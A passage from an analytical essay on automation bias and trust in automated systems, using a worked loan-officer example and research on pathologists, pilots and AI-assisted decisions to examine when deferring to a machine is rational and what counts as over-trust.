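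David Lyell and colleagues' 2017 experiment with medical students offers a different test of the idea that people skip checks when checking takes more effort. Each of the 120 students had one simple case with wrong advice and one with no advice. The reported increases in errors, 33.3% and 65.8%, are best read as percentage points, so wrong advice led 40 more students to miss a prescribing error, and 79 accepted a false alert. Lyell and colleagues also gave the students more complicated cases and interrupted some of them. Both changes should make checking take more effort, so students who were weighing that effort against the benefits should have followed wrong advice more often, but they did not. The harder cases may also have made them more careful, which would hide the effect, but the result does not support the view that the students were sensibly saving effort.

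In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both beginners and experts, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. If people were complacent only because they had not yet worked out the best way to divide their time, practice ought to help. But practice in these experiments often gives people little information about what they are missing.

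### What people stop learning when they stop checking

In the repeat of the gauge experiment, a failure that the participant did not notice disappeared after ten seconds, and nobody told them about it. Someone with the constantly good system faced 24 failures among 192 malfunctions over two hours. If they caught a third, they knew of eight, which would suggest that the system worked about 96% of the time instead of 87.5%. The less they looked, the better the system seemed. (They may have suspected as much. This group had the least confidence in its own monitoring, although the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.)

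Checking is thus also how people learn *r*, which they need to know to decide whether to check. With the bank's figures, the officer should stop checking a group of applicants only if the software is wrong about fewer than 3.75% of them, since 0.0375 × 0.8 × 100 = 3. If the error rate were exactly 3.75%, each check would have a 3% chance of finding an error, and a dozen checks in a row would find nothing about 70% of the time. A dozen good results are therefore little reason to stop. It would take about 100 checks for the chance of finding no errors to fall below 5%. An officer who handles twenty applications a day could check 100 with ordinary incomes in about a week. Checking 100 with irregular incomes, at two a day, would take ten weeks, though the officer would find errors long before then.

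Suppose the officer does all this and rightly stops checking ordinary incomes. A year later a large local employer closes, and the software's error rate for these applicants rises from 1.1% to 10%. Each unchecked application now costs 10 on average, and checking would reduce that to 5. The officer has no quick way of noticing, since bad loans take months to default and wrongful refusals are never discovered. The policy was reasonable when the officer adopted it, but following it means they no longer collect the evidence that would show it needs to change.

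The checking rule leaves this out because it includes only what a check saves on the current application. A check that is not worth making for that saving may still be worth making for what it shows about later applications. If the officer continued to check one ordinary application in twenty, the net loss before the closure would be about 0.11 per application, and they would find an error roughly every six months. After the closure they would find one about every three weeks, which would be a good reason to start checking again.

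People can learn the same false lesson without automation. The Aerossurance article describes a near miss in May 2015 at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so after lunch they assumed they could safely walk back to the site in the same way. One safe walk was very weak evidence, since most walks along a railway line end safely whether or not anyone has stopped the trains.

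*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), by Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky, suggests that people can stop checking without reasoning their way to that decision. Their model, a simple neural network that learns from experience, reproduced several experimental findings, including worse detection under automation, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the effect of periodically handing the task back to the operator. An operator whose system handles most faults learns that doing nothing usually works, and may go on doing nothing without ever having decided that checking costs too much. If so, we can still judge whether it was rational to stop checking, but that judgment may not explain why the operator stopped.

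### When nobody else is checking

Biswas's model extends the learning problem to groups. In it, 400 simulated people each face 100 tasks. They can solve each task alone, accept an AI assistant's answer, or verify the answer first, and they choose based on how accurate they think the assistant is. If they verify the answer, they learn whether it was right. If they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker signal that is biased in the assistant's favour, so a wrong answer may register as partly correct.

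This bias alone did not make everyone stop verifying. How much people over-relied on the assistant depended mainly on how hard the tasks were and how good the assistant was. Learning from each other's results made their opinions more alike but did not make the group more trusting on average. Even a weak and biased signal, repeated often enough, kept their beliefs tied to what the assistant could do.

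The larger change came when people could see others accepting answers unchecked and found the practice more attractive as a result. The overreliance score then rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. A simplified version of the model shows how such a habit can sustain itself. Let *u* be the share of people who do not verify, *s* the strength of the pull from seeing others not verify, *k* the advantage of being careful and *θ* how consistently people choose the better option. The group settles where

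*u* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*(*su* − *k*))).

With *θ* = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.3, there are two stable solutions, at about 7% and 93%. The same people with the same assistant could end up with nearly everyone verifying or almost no one, depending on how they began. In Biswas's full simulation, overreliance rose smoothly rather than jumping suddenly, because people differed from one another and their beliefs kept changing. Making verification visible to others, or weakening the effect of seeing unchecked use, reversed the increase.

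These results come from simulated people, and Biswas chose the strength of the social pull instead of measuring it. They therefore show only that the mechanism could operate in an office, without establishing that it does.

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically.

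Both studies rely on self-reports, and people may not notice the checks they skip. Neither study can show whether the skipped checks were worth making. An employee who lets an assistant tidy the wording of an email and one who copies a legal citation from it would both count among the two-thirds. The first has probably saved time at little risk, but a false citation can do serious harm, and checking it may take only a minute.

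## When the machine contradicts your own evidence

People sometimes check a system's answer and find evidence against it, and sometimes they form their own view before they see the answer. A loan officer, for example, may read an application and decide that the applicant will repay, then see that the software predicts a default. Siding with the software is often sensible rather than biased, even if the officer's first judgment turns out to have been right.

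### How often the better source is right

Suppose the officer's predictions are right 80% of the time and the software's 95% of the time. Suppose also that half of all applicants repay, and that the officer and the software are each as accurate about people who repay as about people who default. Finally, suppose their errors are independent, so the software is no more likely to be wrong about the applicants the officer misjudges than about anyone else.

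Out of 1,000 applications, the software and the officer are both right on 760 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 230. The software is right in 190 of those (0.95 × 0.20 × 1,000) and the officer in 40 (0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000), so when they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time.

An officer who knows nothing more than this should side with the software every time. About one switch in six will replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, but the officer can't tell which. An auditor who later reviewed the files would find 40 cases in which the officer abandoned a right answer for the machine's wrong one, even though the officer had followed the best policy available.

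Usually, though, the officer knows something more. The software is right about only 60% of applicants with irregular incomes. If the officer is still right about 80% of them, the two disagree about 44 in every 100, and the software is right about only 12 of those 44, or 27%. An officer who follows the software on ordinary incomes and their own judgement on irregular ones gets about 970 of the 1,000 applications right, compared with 950 for always following the software.

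The assumption that half of applicants repay also matters. If 90% repay, the software is still right in 83% of all disagreements, but its accuracy depends heavily on which way the two disagree. When the officer predicts a default and the software predicts repayment, the software is right about 98% of the time. When the software predicts a default and the officer predicts repayment, the software is right only about 35% of the time, because defaults are rare.

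### When both make the same mistakes

An officer and a program that both rely on the same credit report will tend to go wrong together. Let *q* be the share of all applications that both get wrong. The officer alone is wrong about 0.20 − *q* of them and the software alone about 0.05 − *q*, so the software is right in

(0.20 − *q*) / (0.25 − 2*q*)

of their disagreements. With independent errors, *q* is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

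| Both wrong (*q*) | Applications they disagree about | Software right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 23% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 19% | 89% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 100% | 5.9% |

When the officer and the software disagree, the software is more likely to be right however much their errors overlap, because 0.20 − *q* is always larger than 0.05 − *q*. The overlap mostly affects how reliable an answer is when they agree. If their errors are independent, an officer whose answer matches the software's can be almost 99% sure of it. In the bottom row, where the officer shares all of the software's mistakes, matching answers are wrong 5.9% of the time, slightly more often than the software's answers in general, so the officer's agreement adds no reassurance.

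### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Always siding with the software resembles what philosophers call *preemptionism*, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons for or against a claim rather than be added to them. Linda Zagzebski defended this view for human authorities, building on work by Joseph Raz. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) considers extending it to AI systems that are reliably better than their users at answering some kind of question.

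The main argument for preemptionism is that if an authority has a better track record than you, deferring to it only partly makes you less accurate than deferring fully. Suppose the officer overrules the software in one disagreement in six, chosen at random, because the software is wrong that often. The officer will then get about 925 applications right instead of 950.

Lange thinks the standard objections to preemptionism apply with more force to AI. One objection is that preemptionism encourages uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, but people impressed by a system's success may assume it has already taken account of whatever they know. A freelance musician might show the officer a signed two-year contract with an orchestra, and the software might have no field for contracts. An officer who assumed that the software's output already reflected the contract would be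 ignoring good evidence.

Another objection, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is that under preemptionism, people who have grown up trusting a bad authority must set aside the reasons that might have led them to question it. Lange worries that AI systems can further entrench this trust by shaping what people read and see. He also thinks AI systems lack the clear signs of failure that human experts may show, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or breaking the rules of their field. This is truer of some systems than of others. Loan software that attaches an accurate probability to each prediction, for example, shows its user which predictions are doubtful.

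Lange also objects that preemption can leave people with no reasons of their own. A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis without an explanation, and then stops considering their own medical reasoning, doesn't understand why the diagnosis might be true.

A preemptionist can answer some of this by being stricter about what counts as an authority. The loan software is an authority on ordinary incomes but not on irregular ones, so a preemptionist need not say that the officer should defer to it about the musician. But someone still has to notice that her income is irregular, and an officer who has stopped thinking about applications may not.

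### Weighing everything together

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, on which the system's answer is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. His version tells the user to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
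- another authority of comparable reliability, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. In routine cases, a preemptionist would give the same advice. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the requirements for such deference but thinks some validated medical-imaging systems come close.

Odds make the disagreement between the two views easier to see. If the software is right 95% of the time, its prediction of default counts 19 to 1 in favour of default. The officer's judgement, right 80% of the time, counts 4 to 1 against. Combined, the odds are 19/4, or 4.75 to 1 for default, which is the 83% from before. An officer who weighs the two correctly therefore sides with the software in every such disagreement, as a preemptionist would.

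The difference is in how confident the officer should be. A preemptionist, who sets aside their own judgement, is 95% confident whether or not they would have agreed with the software. An officer who counts both judgements is 83% confident after a disagreement and almost 99% confident after an agreement. The officer's judgement never outweighs the software's, but it helps in deciding which applications to check. With the same costs and detection rate as in the earlier checking example, checking an application they disagree about saves almost 14 on average, while checking one they agree about saves only about 1. Checking only the disagreements costs about 2.5 per application on average, compared with 4 for checking everything, if we leave out the time the officer spends forming a view.

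The preemptionist's best reply is that people don't weigh evidence this accurately. Overruling the software improves accuracy only in a group of disagreements where the officer is right more than half the time. The officer is right in 17% of disagreements overall and in 73% of those about irregular incomes, so an officer who knows where the software fails can find such a group. An officer who goes by hunches may not, and if they overrule the software 50 times and are right 20 times, they correct 20 predictions and introduce 30 errors. An employer that can't tell these officers apart might reasonably ask all of them to defer.

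Lange's fourth condition is open to this reply because it does not say how strong the new reason must be. Suppose signed contracts like the musician's are five times as common among people who repay as among people who default. For applicants with irregular incomes, the software's prediction of default means odds of only 1.5 to 1 that she will default, and the contract changes these to better than 3 to 1 that she will repay. If the software were right 98.9% of the time about people like her, the odds of default would be about 90 to 1, and the contract would only reduce them to 18 to 1, which still makes default about 95% likely. The contract gives the officer a reason that the software did not use, so the officer should think again in both cases, but it should change the decision only in the first.

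### Reasoning first and looking second

People may have reasons to keep thinking for themselves other than getting the next answer right. One view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that reasoning well is part of living well and takes practice, so people who hand their judgements to machines lose something even if the machines are always right. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we should defer to a future superintelligence wherever we can, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours.

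The *principle of epistemic heed* is a compromise between them. Under this principle, people should reason for themselves as much as possible while paying careful attention to the machine's answer. They should form a judgement, try to understand how the machine reached its own, compare the two and lean towards the machine where it is clearly superior.

One objection to heeding a perfect machine is that it takes longer than deferring to it and gives no better answers. One can reply that the extra effort gives the user practice, just as people walk instead of driving for the exercise. That reply is fair when only the user is delayed, but less persuasive when a patient or a loan applicant is waiting, since they get little from the user's practice.

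With imperfect machines, heeding has a more direct benefit, provided that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. An officer who sees the software's prediction first may drift towards it without noticing and share its errors, like the officer in the last row of the table. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the prediction is right. The principle gives less guidance when a disagreement remains after careful comparison, because the officer still needs to know which source is more accurate in such cases.

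### Whether strong automation bias exists

Strong automation bias means following a system after attending to evidence against it. If doing so is often the right policy, a sceptic may doubt that the bias exists. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection. People who switch to the machine's answer may be unsure of their own and have found the machine reliable, in which case switching is rational. That would leave only people who are confident that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway, and it is hard to believe that there are many of them.

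Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly when it far outperforms people at something they cannot verify. But they reject the objection for two reasons. The first concerns the concept of over-trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and researchers assess this by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct. People's confidence in their own judgement may affect how much they trust the system, but on this account it is not a criterion for whether that trust is well calibrated.

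Their second reason is an example in which a loan officer assesses a small-business applicant whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. The officer judges the applicant likely to be creditworthy, with a confidence of 2 out of 4 ("not confident"). An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with gig-economy incomes, but defers to it anyway, citing their generally good experience with it. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, we can justifiably call it biased, however little confidence the officer had in their own judgment.

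The outcome of a single decision can't show whether someone over-trusted the machine. An officer who trusts the 95% accurate software exactly as much as it deserves will still make 40 harmful switches in 1,000 applications, and none of them will be due to over-trust. Outcomes across many decisions can show over-trust if we know how often people should expect that kind of switch to be right and compare this with how often their switches were right.

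Self-confidence is also more relevant than Jovchevski and colleagues allow. It may have no bearing on how reliable the system is, but whether to switch also depends on one's own reliability, which people can often judge only by how confident they feel. Suppose that with applicants like this one the software is right 60% of the time and the unsure officer only 55%. The software would then be right in about 55% of their disagreements, so siding with it would be slightly better, even for an officer who knew all about the missing gig-economy data.

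The example still seems to describe a real bias, because the officer defers on the basis of general experience with the system, which comes mostly from applicants with ordinary incomes. The officer knows that this experience may not apply to this applicant, which is an undercutting defeater, and relies on it anyway. That is a mistake in reasoning even if the applicant would have defaulted, so the argument doesn't need the words "if the decision turns out to be wrong". Deferring would not be a mistake if the officer had compared their own accuracy with the software's for this kind of applicant and decided that the software was a little better.

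Strong automation bias is therefore possible, but spotting it requires knowing what people knew and how accurate they and the system were in cases of that kind. (Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which labelling advice as coming from an AI made people more willing to act against their own assessment.)

### The pathologists who changed their minds

Jovchevski and colleagues' main empirical example of strong bias is the tumour-cell experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Its 28 participants included pathologists, pathology residents and other trained laboratory staff. They saw the same 20 images once without AI help and once with it, two weeks apart, and each time half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experiment used a real AI, which was very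 accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

The researchers classed an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In each of the 67 switches, a participant moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong estimate 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times.

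These numbers are compatible with switches helping as often as they harmed. Of the 67 switches, 29 (43%) helped, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.43 ± 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57/67), or about 31% to 55%. A fair coin tossed 67 times would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the switches as independent when they came from 28 people looking at the same 20 images.

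The interval does rule out, at least roughly, the 83% that the loan officer could expect from much more accurate software. The experts gained much less from switching than they would have from deferring to a clearly superior system. That might be because they trusted the AI too much. It might also be because the AI was not much better than they were on the images where it disagreed with them, and they had no quick way to find that out.

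To judge how well the experts chose when to follow the AI, we would also need to know how often they kept their first answer. Suppose the AI gave them 200 chances to abandon a correct answer and 50 chances to correct a wrong one. They would have followed it in 19% of the first group and 58% of the second, which would show good judgement about when to listen. If the totals were reversed, they would have followed 76% of the AI's bad advice and only about 15% of its good advice. Rosbach and colleagues give neither total, though they say the experts were largely unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right.

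Some of the 67 switches may not have been responses to the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent, and somebody who wrote 27% in the first round could easily write 23% two weeks later with no advice. If the AI's estimate was also below 25%, the experiment would record a switch. A third round, in which the experts estimated the images again without help, would have shown how often this happens.

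On the finer scale of percentage points, the experts' average error fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. There were 19 harmful switches out of 280 in each condition. The estimates after these switches were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such scattered estimates, this difference could easily be due to chance.

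### How far people move towards advice

Counting the times people crossed a line leaves out smaller movements. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, went back to the same data to measure them. A common measure in research on advice is the *weight of advice*,

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates a risk at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 20% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, although general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54.

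The AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence was greater under time pressure, though their own estimates still counted for slightly more. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring bias, a tendency to give disproportionate weight to an initial piece of information.

Anyone who uses advice at all will move towards it, however, so the movement alone is not evidence of bias. The classic anchoring experiments showed that even an irrelevant number could shift people's estimates, and the AI's estimate was far from irrelevant. We need to know how much weight it deserved. If the two sources have independent errors and neither leans consistently high or low, the average error (measured by its square) is smallest when the advice gets a weight of

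*e*² / (*e*² + *a*²),

where *e* is the typical size of the expert's errors and *a* that of the AI's. Equal errors call for a weight of one half. If the AI's errors are half as large as the expert's, it should get four-fifths, and if they are twice as large, one-fifth. Since this AI was excellent on some images and poor on others, a weight of about one half may have been too little for the first and too much for the second. An average cannot show whether the experts could tell them apart.

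The 2026 analysis also included confidence, which the sceptic about strong bias thinks is what matters. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, and so did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. We would expect this if people deferred because they were unsure of themselves. But it doesn't support the sceptic's claim that they deferred *rationally* unless the less confident estimates were also less accurate, because people can be unsure when they are right.

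However, experts who relied more on the AI were also more confident in their aided estimates. This is harder to explain as careful weighing, because someone who follows a machine against their own judgement should usually end up less sure than someone whose judgement it confirmed, like the loan officer at 83% instead of 99%. But people who thought highly of the AI may simply have both followed it and felt reassured by it.

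### Seeing evidence that isn't there

So far we have assumed that people know the evidence against the machine and have to decide how much weight to give it. Parasuraman and Manzey pointed out in 2010 that little research had examined whether people who make commission errors weigh that evidence badly or neglect it. Skitka had tried to separate these explanations in an earlier study of 70 students.

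The students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. A quick test made sure every student knew what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices, in which the computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time and the nearest airport was either close or far.

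Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, whether it was the computer or the gauges and however far away the airport was. When each choice of the computer was scored +1 and each choice of the gauges −1, the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that the students who followed false directives in her flight simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting what they saw.

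Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this to mean that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But those preferences may have affected only ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, so a student who followed the more reliable source whenever there was one, and the computer in every tie, would score exactly 6/18, or 0.33. That student would never have chosen the less reliable source.

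The study shows that people need not favour a machine when they can see both answers and both track records. Pilots may not weigh evidence as well, because they have the harder task of estimating the percentages in the air, whereas the students read them off a page.

Pilots may not see the evidence clearly even when they look. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) studied professional pilots in a simulator and found omission errors in 55% of the events designed to allow them. When a false alert indicated an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% of them recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

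Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues noticed this only when they reexamined the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

The false memories suggest that an alert can change what pilots think they see, which is a different error from failing to look or giving the machine too much weight. Suppose the alert makes a fire 4 times as likely as not, and a normal temperature reading is ten times as common when there is no fire. A pilot who reads a normal temperature correctly and weighs both pieces of evidence should put the chance of fire at about 29%. A pilot who gives the gauge too little weight has *misweighed* the evidence, while one who sees a high temperature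 because the alert led them to expect it has *misperceived* the evidence. If a high reading is ten times as common when there is a fire, the odds of fire for the pilot who misperceived the gauge become 40 to 1, and shutting down the engine is a reasonable response to what they think they saw. They have in effect counted the alert twice, once directly and once through the gauge reading it made them imagine.

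Pilots might also have misremembered the signs when they explained their decisions later, in which case their false memories are little evidence of what they saw at the time. If they did misperceive the gauges, their error fits neither the weak form of automation bias, because they consulted the evidence, nor the strong form, because they never took it to contradict the alert. Telling them how unreliable the alert was would be of limited use, because they would believe the gauge had confirmed it.

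## Trust in machines and what makes it excessive

People often explain errors like the pilots' by saying that they trusted the machine too much. This explanation assumes that a person can trust a machine, which many philosophers deny, and that we can say how much trust would have been right.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier drew the usual distinction between trust and reliance in 1986. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a colleague who walks past your door every day at five minutes to noon, and you start using this as your signal to go and teach. If the colleague stays home one day, you may be late and disappointed, but you have no grounds for complaint, because you were only relying on them. If they had promised to knock and didn't, you could feel betrayed, because you had trusted them. Baier thought we can rely on objects but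 trust only people.

Philosophers who accept the distinction disagree about what we attribute to the people we trust. Baier thought it was goodwill, while Karen Jones thinks it is a readiness to treat our dependence as a reason to act, and Katherine Hawley thinks it is a commitment. Loan software has none of these, so on all three accounts a loan officer cannot strictly trust it, let alone over-trust it. The officer can still *over-rely* on it, by acting on its predictions when it isn't accurate enough to justify doing so. They can also wrongly attribute one of these qualities to it, for instance by assuming that it would have warned them of a problem as a conscientious colleague would. Trust of that sort is excessive however accurate the software is.

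Another possibility is that the officer trusts the software's makers too much. Sanford Goldberg argues that when a device fails us, we are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is thinking about what has happened to that rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions.

Nguyen accepts that trust in people often works as Baier's followers describe, but thinks there is another kind, which we can have towards a rope, the ground or a search engine. Trusting something in this sense means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. You are disposed to accept what the thing gives you straight away and to brush aside doubts about doing so. Strong enough evidence can still make you stop and think, but it has to be stronger than what would have counted if you had been deliberating from the start.

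A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope but keeps worrying about it, while an experienced climber relies on it just as much and thinks only about the climb. Nguyen also describes losing this kind of trust after another driver swerved into his car. He still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

Nguyen thinks a climber can literally trust a rope, but he cares more about the attitude than about the word. Critics may call this a metaphor, but the difference between the two climbers is real whatever we call it. The attitude is useful because nobody has time to question everything they depend on. Nguyen treats his phone's calendar this way, assuming that he has nowhere to be if it doesn't alert him. An omission error involves the same habit in a case where the lack of an alert is misleading.

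On this account, over-trust is a kind of gullibility, which means being too quick to let something guide your thoughts and actions without question. Nguyen's modern example is the early adopter who builds every new device into their life without considering how it might change them. The risk continues after adoption, because a company can alter a search engine without its users knowing.

The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated how reliable their aid was. If trust is a belief about reliability, they trusted it too little, but on Nguyen's account they may still have trusted it too much. He imagines a memory researcher who has doubts about human memory in general, including her own, but still trusts her memory because she never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. The students could likewise have doubted the aid in general while accepting each directive as it came.

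### Staying ready to doubt

*Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust in AI, uses Nguyen's account to argue against two groups. "Trust sceptics" say that trusting an AI system is a category mistake. "Trust enthusiasts" say that once developers have built trustworthy AI, we can and should trust it. The paper argues that people can trust AI systems, in the unquestioning sense, but should never do so blindly, because any judgement that a system is trustworthy may be wrong. Trust should come with *epistemic vigilance*, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of a malfunction appear. This vigilance does not involve actively looking for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust.

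A vigilant user's attitude is close to a state that Nguyen places between trust and distrust. On an ordinary hiking path, Nguyen doesn't test every step, but he doesn't resist looking down when the path gets bumpy either. The vigilant user differs only in needing a somewhat stronger sign of trouble before checking.

Vigilance of this kind works when failures are visible. A loan officer would notice if the software predicted that every applicant in one week would default. But when it wrongly predicts that a freelance musician will default, the prediction looks like any other, and an alarm that fails to sound gives no sign that it has failed. To catch these failures, someone has to check cases that look normal, for example by reviewing one in every twenty ordinary applications. If these checks count as an active search for failures, vigilance without such a search is not enough, and a user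 who wants to keep the unquestioning attitude needs someone else to do the checking.

### When nobody can answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, asks when a scientist is justified in relying on an object, setting aside whether people can feel trust towards one. Scientists, she points out, depend on colleagues whose work they often lack the expertise to check. Many philosophers of science conclude that scientists must trust those colleagues in Baier's demanding sense, as people who could betray them by cheating or being careless. This trust is far from unquestioning, since scientists document their work so that others can check it, and reviewers look for mistakes. But these safeguards also depend on people who can be blamed if they do their part badly.

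The accepted account of trust in science allows scientists to rely on instruments as long as somebody understands how they work, takes responsibility for them and deserves trust. Opaque AI does not meet these conditions because nobody can fully grasp how it reaches its results, and it cannot take responsibility for them itself. Koskinen therefore calls reliance on it blind. Koskinen also argues that two proposed solutions conflict with the accepted account. The first treats the AI as a junior colleague, but scientists cannot trust a colleague whom nobody can hold responsible, at least in the sense the account requires. The second treats the scientist and the AI as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole, which would make the scientist answer for a process they cannot follow.

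A computational reliabilist would reply that someone can answer for having tested a system without understanding its steps. That seems right, and it makes the reliance less blind than Koskinen suggests. But scientists also trust one another to make acceptable value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. Training a model can fix these trade-offs without anyone having chosen them. Whoever tested the loan software could answer for the 95% accuracy figure, but perhaps nobody decided that the tenth of applicants with irregular incomes should bear four-fifths of the errors. An officer might know the software's exact accuracy and still have no one to ask why its errors are concentrated in that group.

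### Matching trust to what a system can do

Researchers who study automation mostly set aside the dispute about agents. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, count a machine as an agent if it acts on someone's behalf. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator may trust an autopilot but still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so isn't worth the effort.

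The idea that trust should match capability goes back to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, cite it for an ideal in which a user's trust exactly matches what the system can do. Lee and See use *distrust* to mean trust that falls short of what a system can do, the opposite of over-trust. Their example of people trusting automation when they shouldn't is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of too little trust is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

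*Calibration*, the overall match between trust and capability, can hide serious mistakes, and Lee and See add two measures. *Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if a system's accuracy varies from 60% to 99% and the user's trust barely changes. *Specificity* is how closely trust matches the capability of a particular part of the system, or the system's performance at a particular time. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. If their trust also has high temporal specificity, they would trust the autopilot less as soon as conditions worsened.

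Suppose a loan officer gives every prediction by the loan software a 95% chance of being correct. Since 95% of the predictions are correct, the officer is calibrated on average. But the software is right for 98.9% of applicants with ordinary incomes and 60% of those with irregular ones. The officer trusts it 3.9 percentage points too little for the first group and 35 points too much for the second. These errors cancel out because the first group is nine times as large.

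A standard way to score confidence shows what the average conceals. Take the probability that the officer gave each prediction of being right, subtract it from 1 if the prediction was right or from 0 if it was wrong, square the result and average over all cases. A lower score is better. An officer who always says 95% scores

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

An officer who is 98.9% confident in the machine for ordinary incomes and 60% confident for irregular ones scores about 0.034. Both officers are calibrated on average, and the second does better only because they trust the machine more for ordinary incomes than for irregular ones.

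The same problem can develop over time. After a large local employer closes, an officer who still trusts the software at 98.9% for ordinary incomes may now over-trust it without having changed their mind.

Lee and See's account of trust suggests how an officer might anticipate such problems. They say people base their trust on information about a system's *performance*, the *process* by which it works and the *purpose* for which its designers built it. A success rate describes performance, but an average doesn't show where the failures will be. An officer who knew that the software was built for salaried applicants, or that it assumed a steady monthly income, could guess that it would have problems with freelancers before seeing any errors.

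Matching trust exactly to capability also requires a common scale. Officers can state their trust as a probability, but questionnaires usually use rating scales. If someone rates their trust in a system at 6 out of 7 and the system is right 95% of the time, they don't necessarily trust it too little, even though 6/7 is only about 86%. Ratings can show whether trust rises and falls with reliability, but they are poor evidence that it is too high or too low. Trust as Nguyen describes it, an unquestioning attitude, is even harder to match to a percentage. Whether it is reasonable to stop questioning a system depends on the harm its errors would do and the effort that checking takes, as well as on its success rate.

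### Over-trusting without being at fault

Suppose an auditor with an excellent record tests the loan software and reports that it is right 95% of the time for every kind of applicant. A mix-up in the files has spoiled the audit, and the true figure is 75%. A loan officer reads the report carefully and trusts the software to be right 95% of the time.

This officer over-trusts the software by 20 points but is clearly blameless, because they relied on the best evidence they had and could not have known about the files. It is less clear whether their trust is *justified*. Over-trust is more trust than a system's reliability warrants, but "warrants" can mean several things. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" broadly, to include both "justified" and "well-grounded".

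Internalists think that justification depends on what a person can tell from their own point of view, so they would count the officer's trust as justified. Another officer might have an identical report on software that really is right 95% of the time. The two officers have the same reasons, so an internalist would say that they are equally justified and that the first is unlucky.

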